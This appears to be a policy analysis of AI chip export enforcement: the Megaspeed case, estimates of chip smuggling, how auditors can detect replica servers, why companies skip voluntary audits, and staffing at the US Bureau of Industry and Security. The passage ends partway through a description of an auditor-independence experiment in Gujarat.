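On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies on its Entity List, so each now needs a US licence that officials will probably refuse. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which says Apex never diverted restricted chips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the rule is based on a "significant risk" of diversion. This standard is much lower than proof, but officials can reasonably use it to decide who gets chips next. It doesn't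 establish whether any of Megaspeed's chips reached China, which chips they were, or who used them.

### What could Megaspeed's own census settle?

On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its export compliance. The announcement is welcome because there has been no full count.

A good census would start from a list that did not come from Megaspeed. Nvidia and the server makers know which machines they sold, and customs offices know which ones crossed the border. If the law firm took serial numbers from those records and found nearly all the chips at working data centres, this would be strong evidence against large-scale smuggling. A census of only the chips that Megaspeed pointed out could count them correctly and still miss every chip that had been moved elsewhere.

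Megaspeed also chose the law firm, and presumably pays it. A company that investigates itself through its lawyers can usually keep the report confidential, so outsiders may see the result only if Megaspeed likes it. Publishing the method and the list of sites before the count began would help with this, though less than letting Singapore's police or the Commerce Department choose a second sample.

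Timing is another weakness, because a count made in the winter of 2026 shows only where the chips are at that point, about 18 months after the buying rush.

### How much hardware has gone astray?

Nobody can work out the total from these cases, because the published figures measure different things. The firmest figure comes from a smaller case in Texas. Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling offences involving $160 million worth of Nvidia chips meant for China and Hong Kong, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The local US attorney called it the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Officials seized some of the chips, so even this figure doesn't show how much arrived.

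The largest allegation comes from the news site The Information, which alleges that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary moved at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to UA.News' *Nvidia removes Singapore from geographic reporting*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The allegation is hard to reconcile with the customs data, since $7.5 billion is well above the $4.6 billion that Megaspeed is supposed to have imported. The customs figure is a minimum and stops in November 2025, so both figures could be right only if the customs data missed a great deal or the imports continued afterwards.

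| Figure | What it measures | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $160 million | Chips in the Hsu case, some of them seized | Guilty plea |
| $510 million | Super Micro servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025 | One defendant has pleaded guilty, one denies the charges, one is missing |
| $2.5 billion | All purchases by the customer in the Super Micro case | As above; prosecutors don't say how much stayed outside China |
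| $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported | A press estimate from customs data; not in itself evidence of a crime |
| $7.5 billion | Chips that The Information says Megaspeed moved to China | Denied, with no charges |

The rows can't be added together, because the same servers could appear in more than one. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations over the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Malaysian customs also stopped at least five illicit shipments of advanced chips in 2026, according to The Standard's *Megaspeed*. Both counts leave out smuggling that went undetected.

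Megaspeed's imports averaged about $34,000 per chip, including the servers. At that price, $510 million would buy roughly 15,000 chips. If they were all as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days.

### Why a bigger sample may not help

An auditor who can't test every server will test a sample. Suppose that a share *f* of the servers are false, meaning that a replica or an empty box stands where a real one should be. The auditor picks *n* of them at random and tests each one. The test catches a false server with probability *s*. Any one pick then exposes the fraud with probability *f* × *s*, because the server must be false and the test must also work. The chance that at least one of the *n* picks exposes the fraud is

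*P* = 1 − (1 − *f* × *s*)ⁿ

If 30% of the servers are false and the auditor tests 20, a perfect test (*s* = 1) gives a 99.9% chance of detection. A test that works half the time still gives 96%. But if the auditor checks only what the deceiver controls, such as a label on a box or a list that the customer typed up, then *s* is zero, and so is the chance of detection, no matter how many servers the auditor tests.

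When *f* × *s* is small, the auditor needs a sample of about 3 ÷ (*f* × *s*) for a 95% chance of detection. If only 1% of the servers are false, the auditor needs to sample 299 servers with a perfect test, or 598 with one that works half the time. A larger sample can therefore make up for a mediocre test, but no sample is large enough if the test can't detect false servers at all. Shavit's calculation of how many chips to inspect each year assumes that the record on each chip is genuine.

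In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the servers that should have been in storage had already gone to China, which would put *f* near 1. If every server inspected was false, five tests that each had a 50% chance of detecting a false server would have exposed the fraud with 97% probability, so the sample size is very unlikely to have been the problem.

The 96% figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that each test succeeds or fails independently. Replicas tend to be alike, so a test that misses one will probably miss them all. If there is a 50% chance that the auditor's method can detect this kind of replica at all, the chance of detection is about 50%, whether the auditor tests 20 chips or 2,000. The auditor would then gain much more from adding a different test than from testing more chips the same way.

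The formula also assumes that the auditor picks at random. If the customer decides which rooms to open, the false servers will be in the others, and *f* will be zero in the rooms the auditor sees. Managing an auditor's access, as prosecutors allege Chang did, can therefore undermine an audit as much as a good replica can.

### What makes a test harder to fool

The simplest improvement is for auditors to run a known calculation on the servers they inspect. The replicas in the indictment didn't work, so testing a few would have exposed them at once. The auditor should connect to each server directly, so that a real machine elsewhere can't supply the answer. At 15 minutes each, testing 299 servers takes about 75 hours, which is little time for a purchase worth billions.

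Unannounced inspections are harder to fool because staging a warehouse takes time. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared the replicas before the Commerce Department arrived. A customer who might be inspected on any day would have to keep replicas in place all year, and many more people would be likely to see them. But US officials have no general right to enter a warehouse in another country, and the number of visits also depends on how many officers they have. A seller could get around the lack of access by writing unannounced audits into the sales contract.

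Independent records can test the claim without anyone entering the building. Singapore's police were looking for such records when they asked other countries for information. For Megaspeed, electricity records would be useful. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 136,000 of them at full load would need roughly 95 megawatts, excluding cooling. The Malaysian trade ministry describes Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix as a tenant at data centres in Malaysia, so the landlords and the power company should know whether the sites draw anything like that much power. If they don't, the chips may simply be in storage, and an inspector could ask where.

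Some records, such as Nvidia's reports of revenue by location, don't show where the chips are. In the quarter ending in July 2025, Nvidia reported $10.2 billion of revenue from customers billed in Singapore, but it has explained that customers use Singapore for invoices and that almost all the goods go elsewhere. In the next quarter, it stopped reporting that figure and began listing revenue by the location of each customer's headquarters.

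Whoever picks the auditor decides how hard the other tests will be. A friendly auditor can announce the visit a month ahead, read the labels and accept the customer's list, all without lying. If the seller's sales staff or the customer can choose the auditor, an outsider should assume *s* is low until the auditor shows what the test was. Location reports from the chips might one day allow remote checks, which would remove some of this discretion if the chips themselves are trustworthy.

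Suppose an inspector found all 136,000 of Megaspeed's chips in the right racks and working. Megaspeed would have answered the smuggling allegation, but the inspector still wouldn't know who had been using the chips. The November 2026 limit on renting to restricted-country companies, about 758 H100s, is only around 0.6% of that number. If all 136,000 chips were only as fast as an H100, they could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two days at 40% utilisation. An inspector who counted the chips on Monday and again on Friday could therefore get the same number both times and miss an entire training run in between.

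## Are audits completed when they are optional?

An audit could catch a training run between two chip counts only if it covered usage records as well as hardware. None of the laws described so far requires compute providers to commission such an audit. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many do so voluntarily, so the evidence has to come from other industries and from AI developers.

### The case for leaving audits voluntary

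Voluntary audits can start sooner than those required by law. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, while Illinois' law doesn't require annual audits until 2028. New York City passed a law on audits of hiring software in late 2021, delayed it twice and brought it into force in July 2023.

Companies and auditors can also learn what works before a legislature prescribes a method. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is mostly critical of voluntary schemes, but acknowledges that they let companies try different approaches, pursue goals other than legal safety, and use one approach in several countries. BIS similarly told Senate investigators that cooperation works better than a regulation, which would have to suit both manufacturers and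 distributors. The argument for experimenting first is strong for training runs, because nobody has yet shown how to audit a run on 20,000 chips.

Confidentiality is another advantage. A company that commissions its own audit can show the auditor customer records and code on agreed terms, and learn about its mistakes without giving a regulator evidence against it. BIS worried that the Senate's requests for documents would discourage chip makers from cooperating with the bureau. The investigators rejected this argument, but the worry has some basis, since people write less candidly when they expect a hearing.

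Finally, customers may demand audits even where no law requires them, since a data centre can lose a contract to a rival with a better report. Cyber insurers, which already ask applicants about their security, could also encourage audits by charging more to data centres whose customer checks have never been audited. For training runs, such pressure from customers and insurers still looks more like a possibility than an established practice.

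### Why silence should give bad companies away

Customer demand could be enough to get optional audits completed, according to an economic argument usually called unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate papers in 1981.

Suppose companies' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company knows its own score and can prove it for free. Customers pay according to the quality they expect. If every company stayed silent, customers would expect 50, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing its score. Customers would then expect only 25 from the silent companies, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too. This continues until only the worst company has no reason to publish. Customers can then infer that a silent company is the worst, and no law is needed to make the others disclose.

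The argument fails if proof is expensive. Suppose publishing an audited score costs a company the equivalent of 10 points of quality. A company with score *x* gains from publishing only if *x* − 10 is more than the score customers expect from silent companies, which is *x*/2 when every company below *x* stays silent. The two are equal at *x* = 20, so every company below 20 stays silent. If publishing costs 50 points, even the best company gains nothing from it.

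It also fails if a company may have no audit result to publish. If half of all companies have never been audited, for reasons unrelated to their quality, customers can't tell them from companies hiding a bad result. In the example above, if publishing costs nothing, audited companies scoring below about 41 can stay silent and pass for unaudited ones. This matters a lot for AI, where most companies could honestly say that no auditor has ever examined their training runs.

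Customers must also notice when a company doesn't publish an audit report, and care about it. A person choosing a chatbot probably doesn't know that an audit of training compute could exist. And the argument holds only if publication affects nothing but what customers will pay. A published report may also give evidence to a plaintiff, trade secrets to a rival or a lead to a prosecutor. A company with a fairly good report might keep it private for any of these reasons, so customers can't infer much about the company's quality from the lack of a published report.

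Customers may fail to treat a data centre's refusal to disclose information as a bad sign. BIS's November 2026 rule partly makes up for this, because a data centre that refuses to describe its customer checks may be unable to get chips.

### A simple model of the decision

A company will complete a voluntary audit if

*B* > *C* + *L*

where *B* is the benefit to the company, such as new customers and faults caught early, *C* is the cost of the audit, and *L* is the expected loss from bad findings. If a law requires the audit, skipping it also carries an expected penalty. With a chance *p* of being caught and a fine *F*, the company completes the audit if

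*B* + *p* × *F* > *C* + *L*

Suppose the benefit is $3 million, the cost is $2 million and the expected loss is $5 million. The audit would leave the company $4 million worse off, so the company won't do one unless the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds $4 million. A $20 million fine would work only if the chance of being caught were above 20%, and a $1 million fine wouldn't be enough even if the regulator caught every offender.

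Even the maximum state penalties for a single violation, $1 million in California and $3 million in New York, would be too small here unless the regulator could count several violations.

The expected loss from bad findings is the main deterrent in this example. Without it, the company would do the audit unprompted, for a profit of $1 million. Yet bad findings often help everyone else, who can then avoid the product or demand a repair. So companies left to themselves will probably complete fewer audits than the public would want, even if every manager calculates correctly.

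A company can also do the audit and hide a bad result. Suppose the $5 million represents a one-in-four chance of findings that would cost $20 million if they became public, and that $2.5 million of the benefit comes from fixing the company's own problems and only $0.5 million from showing customers the report. A private audit is then worth doing, since $2.5 million exceeds the $2 million cost. The company can publish a clean result to earn the other $0.5 million and withhold a bad one. Across many such companies, outsiders would see a 100% pass rate among published audits when the true rate was 75%.

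This works only if the company can keep the report private. If its lawyers expect a court to order the report's release, the company has to count the $5 million again and may prefer not to do the audit.

### What chip makers did when audits were only recommended

BIS recommends, but doesn't require, that exporters audit their whole compliance programme every year and check particular parts more often. The export-control records of American chip makers are therefore a fair test of whether companies complete optional audits.

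The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) examines four chipmakers: AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. The subcommittee's majority staff chose them because investigators kept finding their chips in Russian weapons. Over a year, the staff read thousands of pages of documents and data from the companies and BIS, and held briefings with three of the four.

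None of the four companies audited its whole export programme every year. Analog Devices came closest, auditing parts of the programme each quarter with the aim of covering all of it in a year. Texas Instruments had reviewed fewer than a third of its 15 trade-compliance sites between January 2022 and mid-September 2023. Intel said it carried out several audits and self-assessments a year, but the staff couldn't tell whether any had covered its export programme since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. AMD had no routine annual audit. It said it audits in response to specific problems and had not identified any. This approach is poorly suited to smuggling, because an audit is one of the main ways a company would discover it.

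The companies that did investigate found problems. Analog Devices discovered that brokers were selling its chips to distributors and that its chips were being resold on the open market and on other companies' websites. It banned these sales and set up a team to look for suspicious orders. Texas Instruments found three ways its products could reach buyers on a sanctions list or on its own do-not-sell lists. In the model's terms, the benefit, *B*, was larger than the companies had assumed, although much of it went to Ukraine rather than to shareholders.

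The record was similar for distributors. Texas Instruments and Intel did not routinely audit their distributors' export controls. AMD and Analog Devices included export controls in their distributor audits but didn't audit every distributor every year. Difficulty doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, at least at AMD, where an audit official described such audits as "scripted" and "not difficult".

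Texas Instruments had a contractual right to audit its distributors' compliance. In July 2023 an informant sent it part names, company names and photographs of boxes said to be bound for Russia. The tip involved a customer of its largest distributor. Texas Instruments investigated and blocked the customer, but never audited the distributor's export controls. Katten advises data centres to put audit rights in their contracts, but a data centre will gain little from those rights if it doesn't want to upset a large customer.

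Outside pressure had some effect. A few days before the report appeared in September 2024, Analog Devices told the staff that it planned to audit all its distributors' export controls annually. It also promised to commission an independent assessment of its own programme, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Calls for Chipmakers to Boost Export Compliance, Scrutinize Distributors* (2024). These were promises rather than completed audits, and the company made them after a year of answering a Senate inquiry.

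A second report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, also titled *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (December 2024), examined the regulator, BIS. BIS officials agreed that they had the legal power to require specific elements in a compliance programme or to insist on reviewing it. They had chosen to offer voluntary reviews instead. Between the start of fiscal year 2022 and May 2024, BIS reviewed the compliance plans of only four semiconductor-related companies. AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments were not among them.

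Four companies are too few to give a completion rate, and the staff picked them because something had gone wrong with their exports. The staff were also arguing for tougher rules. But they could ask for internal records, so their findings are better evidence than anything based on websites that audits were not done, rather than just not published.

### New York's compulsory audits that employers could treat as optional

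New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites. In practice, they have a good deal of choice about whether to commission an audit, because each employer decides whether its own tool falls under the law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for these audits in October and November 2023, soon after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, as a determined job applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, which the law also requires. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

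The 95% of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover it. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have completed an audit and kept it private or put it somewhere the students couldn't find. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Contacting the employers also turned up two more audits that the students had missed.

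Some audits were certainly done but not published. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down an audit with poor results before the students began their search.

The published results seem to fit the model, in which unfavorable audits go unpublished. Auditors report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8, and US officials often treat anything lower as a warning of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, yet auditors said in interviews that many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below it. Selective publication is the obvious explanation, though *Null Compliance* can't rule out measurement errors.

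Employers also had a financial reason not to publish audits. The law allows a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one.

The chance of paying even that fine seems to have been small. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. City officials had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The city relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline went to the wrong place.

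If an employer that posts nothing has a one-in-17 chance of being caught, the expected penalty for a year is about $32,000. This estimate is rough because the Comptroller's figure comes from employers that did post. The law also isn't clear on whether each tool, applicant or job advert counts as a separate violation, so the maximum fine could be higher. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

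More audits appeared over time, but not many. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one. The city keeps no public collection of the audits, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers could check their data against it.

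### Defence contractors and a buyer that can insist

The US Defense Department has more power over its suppliers than New York has over employers, because it can refuse to buy from them. Contractors that handle sensitive information have long had to score their own cybersecurity on a scale from −203 to +110. Under the department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, outside assessors were also due to start checking many of these contractors from 10 November 2026.

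MeriTalk's *Study* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors that was funded by a company that sells compliance services. The average self-reported score rose from −12 in 2024 to +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026. Over those years, the share of contractors that were extremely or very confident in the accuracy of their score fell from 94% to 65%. The survey doesn't explain the fall, but contractors may have become less willing to vouch for a score once they expected an outsider to check it. A third of those surveyed had not submitted a score.

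Outside certification was much rarer. In May 2026, six months before the requirement was due to start, less than 1% of the roughly 120,000 contractors that would need a certificate had one, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Summit 7 Reaches Milestone* (2026). The estimate comes from Summit 7, which helps contractors get certified and so has a reason to stress how many still lack a certificate.

On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department paused the outside checks for a 60-day review but kept the self-assessments, as Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. It formalised the pause on 3 September. The department said the programme had become too expensive for some companies, and cited an estimate of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment. The equivalent figure for small businesses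 that can assess themselves was about $388,600. If the two groups are otherwise similar, about two-thirds of the cost is unrelated to the outside assessor.

The pause was a natural experiment in what happens when an audit becomes optional. Redspin, a firm that carries out these assessments, surveyed contractors that summer. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it, and 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. This is good evidence for voluntary audits, but it is weaker than it looks because the 78.2% combines companies that hold a certificate with companies that only say they are still trying to get one. Contractors also answered during a pause that was supposed to be short, so the requirement might soon have returned.

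The same survey suggests why they continued. Large contractors pass the requirement down to their suppliers, and only 23.3% of these contractors said they were relaxing it. So a supplier that stopped could lose work even though the government no longer insisted on compliance. Buyers can create demand for audits, at least when they have spent years preparing for a government rule.

The expected loss from bad findings wasn't trivial either. In the other survey, 63% of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment passed at the first attempt, although nearly all had paid for help preparing. Those that didn't pass at first learned something about their security that a self-assessment might have missed.

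### When an audit depends on making a claim

US rules on conflict minerals show how companies can avoid an audit that is required only if they make a voluntary claim. A 2010 law requires listed companies to report whether the tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold in their products comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. The securities regulator originally wanted many of these reports to be independently audited. After an appeals court struck down part of the rule in 2014, the regulator's staff said that a company needed an audit only if it chose to call a product "DRC conflict free".

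About 1,300 companies filed that year, and only a handful included an audit. The rest could avoid an audit by not making the claim, and few customers seem to have punished them for that. In 2017 the staff went further and said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the detailed report.

A similar rule for computing would be easy to write by accident. If only providers that advertise "no undeclared training" needed an audit, most would stop making that claim.

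### How AI companies did on the 2023 commitments

The best evidence on AI developers covers their promises in general rather than audits. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang and colleagues divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

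A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence from the company by the end of 2024, not that the company did nothing. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on the commitment to protect model weights, and the average was 17%. (The body of the study also gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores.) Some of the eleven probably protect their weights reasonably well but don't discuss it publicly.

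Some high scores are also misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that made no such products received full marks.

The results across indicators match the unravelling argument in the cases where it should apply, and match the model in the rest. All sixteen companies reported what their AI models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only two showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only one, Anthropic, disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

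This study included five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, all except xAI, and they scored between 50% (Nvidia) and 83.3%. Given those scores, some of the companies will probably act on the accord, but it is unlikely that all of them will publish enough for outsiders to see that they kept it. They have also promised to hire auditors, which they could do without completing an audit.

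### Which of these cases resemble compute providers?

| Case | What carries over | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' export audits | The industry and the export law are the same, and sellers can leave audit rights unused | Ordinary chips are cheap and pass through many distributors; AI servers are expensive and have far fewer buyers |
| New York's hiring audits | Companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them | Most employers lease their tools and can't look inside them; compute providers control their own machines |
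| Defence certification | A powerful buyer can keep demand going when a rule is paused | Many contractors are small; a large cloud company would barely notice a $600,000 bill |
| Conflict minerals | Companies avoid claims that trigger audits | Minerals are hard to trace; chips have serial numbers |
| 2023 White House commitments | Several large cloud companies are among the signatories | The wording was often vague; an audit of chip time can have a definite scope and end date |

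The problem of companies deciding for themselves carries over most directly to AI computing power, because developers calculate their own training totals. If a developer reports nothing, an outsider can't tell whether the training run was small or the developer deliberately undercounted.

The differences in cost mostly favour compute providers. At the prices in the Megaspeed case, an order of 10,000 chips costs about $340 million, so a $2 million audit would add about 0.6% to the bill. On cost alone, providers should complete audits much more often than small defence contractors. But providers also have larger expected losses. A provider that discovers a forbidden customer may lose that customer, its future supply of chips and its reputation, and these losses grow with the size of the business.

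### Separating a missing audit from an unpublished one

Several of these studies measure what companies published, which is often less important than what they did. A regulator could easily distinguish unpublished audits from audits that were never completed by requiring a short notice whenever an audit ends, giving the site, the period, the auditor's name and what the auditor examined. The findings could stay confidential. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central collection of audits for hiring tools that preserves old versions, and the same approach would work for these notices.

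A requirement to file audit notices should work better for computing than for hiring, because fewer parties would have to file. New York has many employers and no record of which ones use the hiring tools. Relatively few sites can host a training run above the EU's threshold, and chip sellers know where they delivered the hardware. If a regulator listed those sites and one of them filed no notice, the regulator would know that an audit was missing.

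Keeping the findings confidential would also reduce *L*. If that cut the expected loss in the example from $5 million to $1.5 million, the company would be only $0.5 million short, and a $1 million fine would be enough if the chance of being caught were above 50%. Customers would learn less, however, and couldn't put as much pressure on bad providers. Confidentiality still seems worthwhile while so few audits happen, provided that the regulator can read the full report when it has grounds for suspicion.

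A chip supplier could do even more by raising *B*. If a data centre expects to make $10 million from its next shipment of chips and the supplier won't send it without a completed audit, the benefit in the example rises from $3 million to $13 million, well above the $7 million on the other side, even without a fine. But the supplier also has to weigh its own costs and benefits, and it would lose a sale if an audit found a forbidden customer. Texas Instruments had the contract, the right to audit and the photographs, but still did not audit its largest distributor's export controls.

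## How do enforcement staff and auditor independence affect what audits find?

When a supplier doesn't use its audit rights, the checking falls to officials. For AI chips sold abroad, most of these officials work for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS staff completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025, only 54 of them before shipment.

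A check before shipment can stop a sale to an unreliable buyer, while a later check can only show that the chips are gone. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-shipment check. It has other ways to vet buyers, and many of those applications had nothing to do with AI. The annual report doesn't break down the checks by type of goods, so outsiders can't tell from it how many concerned AI chips, though BIS could easily publish that number.

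### How much time does an officer have?

Officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,619. Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of Congress, said in February 2026 that there had been 11 of these officers in the past few years (*RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks at Foreign Affairs South & Central Asia*, 2026), which works out to about 147 checks each. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) lists 12, or about 135 checks each.

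Later sources give a higher number of officers abroad. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) says that BIS wants to go from 25 to over 65, and *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), by the agency's head, Kessler, also starts from 25. The higher number may include posts that Congress funded for 2026, some of which may still be empty. For checks made in fiscal year 2025, 11 or 12 is the better figure.

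An officer who works 1,760 hours a year and makes 147 checks has about 12 hours for each, including travel and paperwork. Suppose that 1% of a buyer's servers are false, and that the officer spends all the available time testing randomly chosen servers, at 15 minutes each, with a test that never fails. If the total number of checks stays the same, the chance of finding a false server depends on the number of officers like this:

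| Officers abroad | Checks each per year | Hours per check | Servers tested | Chance of finding a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 147 | 12 | 48 | 38% |
| 25 | 65 | 27 | 108 | 66% |
| 65 | 25 | 71 | 284 | 94% |

These chances are too high because officers don't spend the whole visit testing, though they can spend an hour on a small buyer and a week on a large one. The table suggests that extra staff would help most in finding a buyer who has diverted a small share of a large order. They would make little difference against a warehouse full of replicas, since a few real tests are enough to expose it and label checks would miss it no matter how many were done.

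The locations of the 12 officers make the shortage worse. In June 2025 they worked from Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. None was based in Latin America. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) singles out five countries for their high risk of diversion, and of these only Singapore had an officer. BIS can send agents from the United States to places without a resident officer, but each trip takes an investigator away from other cases.

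### Has enforcement become stronger?

BIS says it has strengthened enforcement and points mainly to civil and criminal penalties, which rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. Kessler told Congress that earlier penalties had been "anemic" and that many companies had treated export controls as a cost of doing business.

Total penalties are a poor measure of how much cheating an agency detects, because one big case can dominate a year. Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties that BIS imposed in 2025. Judging by the agency's other counts, enforcement got stronger, but by far less than twentyfold. Indictments rose 45%, from 112 to 162, and end-use checks rose about 28%, from just over 1,440 the year before. Detentions of suspect shipments stayed at about 700. Seizures appear to have fallen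 from over 2,600 to 232, a drop so large that the two documents' figures may cover different things.

The agency and its critics agree that it has too few people. Kessler says its enforcement resources are "spread too thin". In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement, told Congress that violators exploit "our limited numbers". According to the 2026 budget request, field agents averaged 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, and many potential violations went unaddressed as a result.

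Peters also wants higher fines. The maximum is now twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is greater. If a smuggler expects a profit of 20% of a deal's value, a fine of twice the value outweighs that profit only when the chance of paying it is above 10%. Peters suggested four times the value as a starting point, according to Lokmat Times' *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* (2026). That would lower the threshold to 5%. Raising fines costs less than hiring agents, but a shell company can close before anyone collects. The more serious threat to the people behind it is therefore prison, for up to 20 years in the Super Micro case.

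### Staff who leave and findings that don't travel

In *Export Controls* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the bureau's resources. Funded enforcement positions grew from 171 in 2013 to 247 in 2024, while end-use checks rose from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,509 in 2023. Checks grew at about the same rate as positions, but GAO pointed out that such counts don't show how long each task takes or how many people it needs.

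GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. The last one dated from 2016, and BIS stopped mentioning it in later budget requests. BIS produced a workload assessment in March 2024, but didn't provide the model behind it when GAO asked for the underlying analysis. The request for more officers may well be right, but nobody outside BIS can tell whether 40 is the right number or what each officer would do during the year.

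Findings don't always reach the people who need them. BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified website that few people in other departments can open, and reviewers at the Department of Energy don't always know that a report exists. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence only because a formal dispute would get them more information. A reviewer in Washington could therefore unknowingly approve an order from a buyer that an officer abroad had already found unreliable.

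Staff turnover at BIS has mostly affected parts of the bureau outside enforcement. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by TTNews, says that the bureau had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its staff, and describes departures mainly among people who write rules and process licences. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked. Most of the bureau's new money for 2026 was for enforcement.

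Losing licensing staff can damage enforcement because investigators need them to establish that a product required a licence. In 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security had 33 technical staff making these judgements for about 150 criminal investigators. The technical staff also help obtain warrants and appear as witnesses. The bureau's 2027 budget request includes 38 more positions for this work.

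Critics think the bureau has made its own job harder. Kamlager-Dove says it gutted the office that coordinated with foreign governments and with its officers abroad, and stopped regular training for exporters. Her complaint about foreign governments matters more for end-use checks, because US officers generally need local cooperation to enter a building. Peters told the February hearing that he had not yet seen evidence of long delays to checks in China, though he agreed that a year's wait would be unreasonable. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that BIS had added nobody to its Entity List between October 2025 and late July 2026. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026.

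*BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that BIS asked Congress for 40 more officers abroad and nearly 290 more agents. Kessler said the request would bring enforcement to 669 positions, up from 299, and its budget to $301 million, up from $122 million. Even at that size, the bureau couldn't watch every data centre, so it would still rely on companies to check their customers and on private auditors to check companies. BIS can sometimes require an audit. According to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials paid $252 million in February 2026 to settle an export case and also agreed to two annual audits. How much such audits find will depend partly on whom the auditor wants to please.

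### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Those with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

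They took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under the new arrangement for two years, while the rest went on hiring auditors as before. The new arrangement made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit and the same whatever the auditor found.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of the audited factories and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
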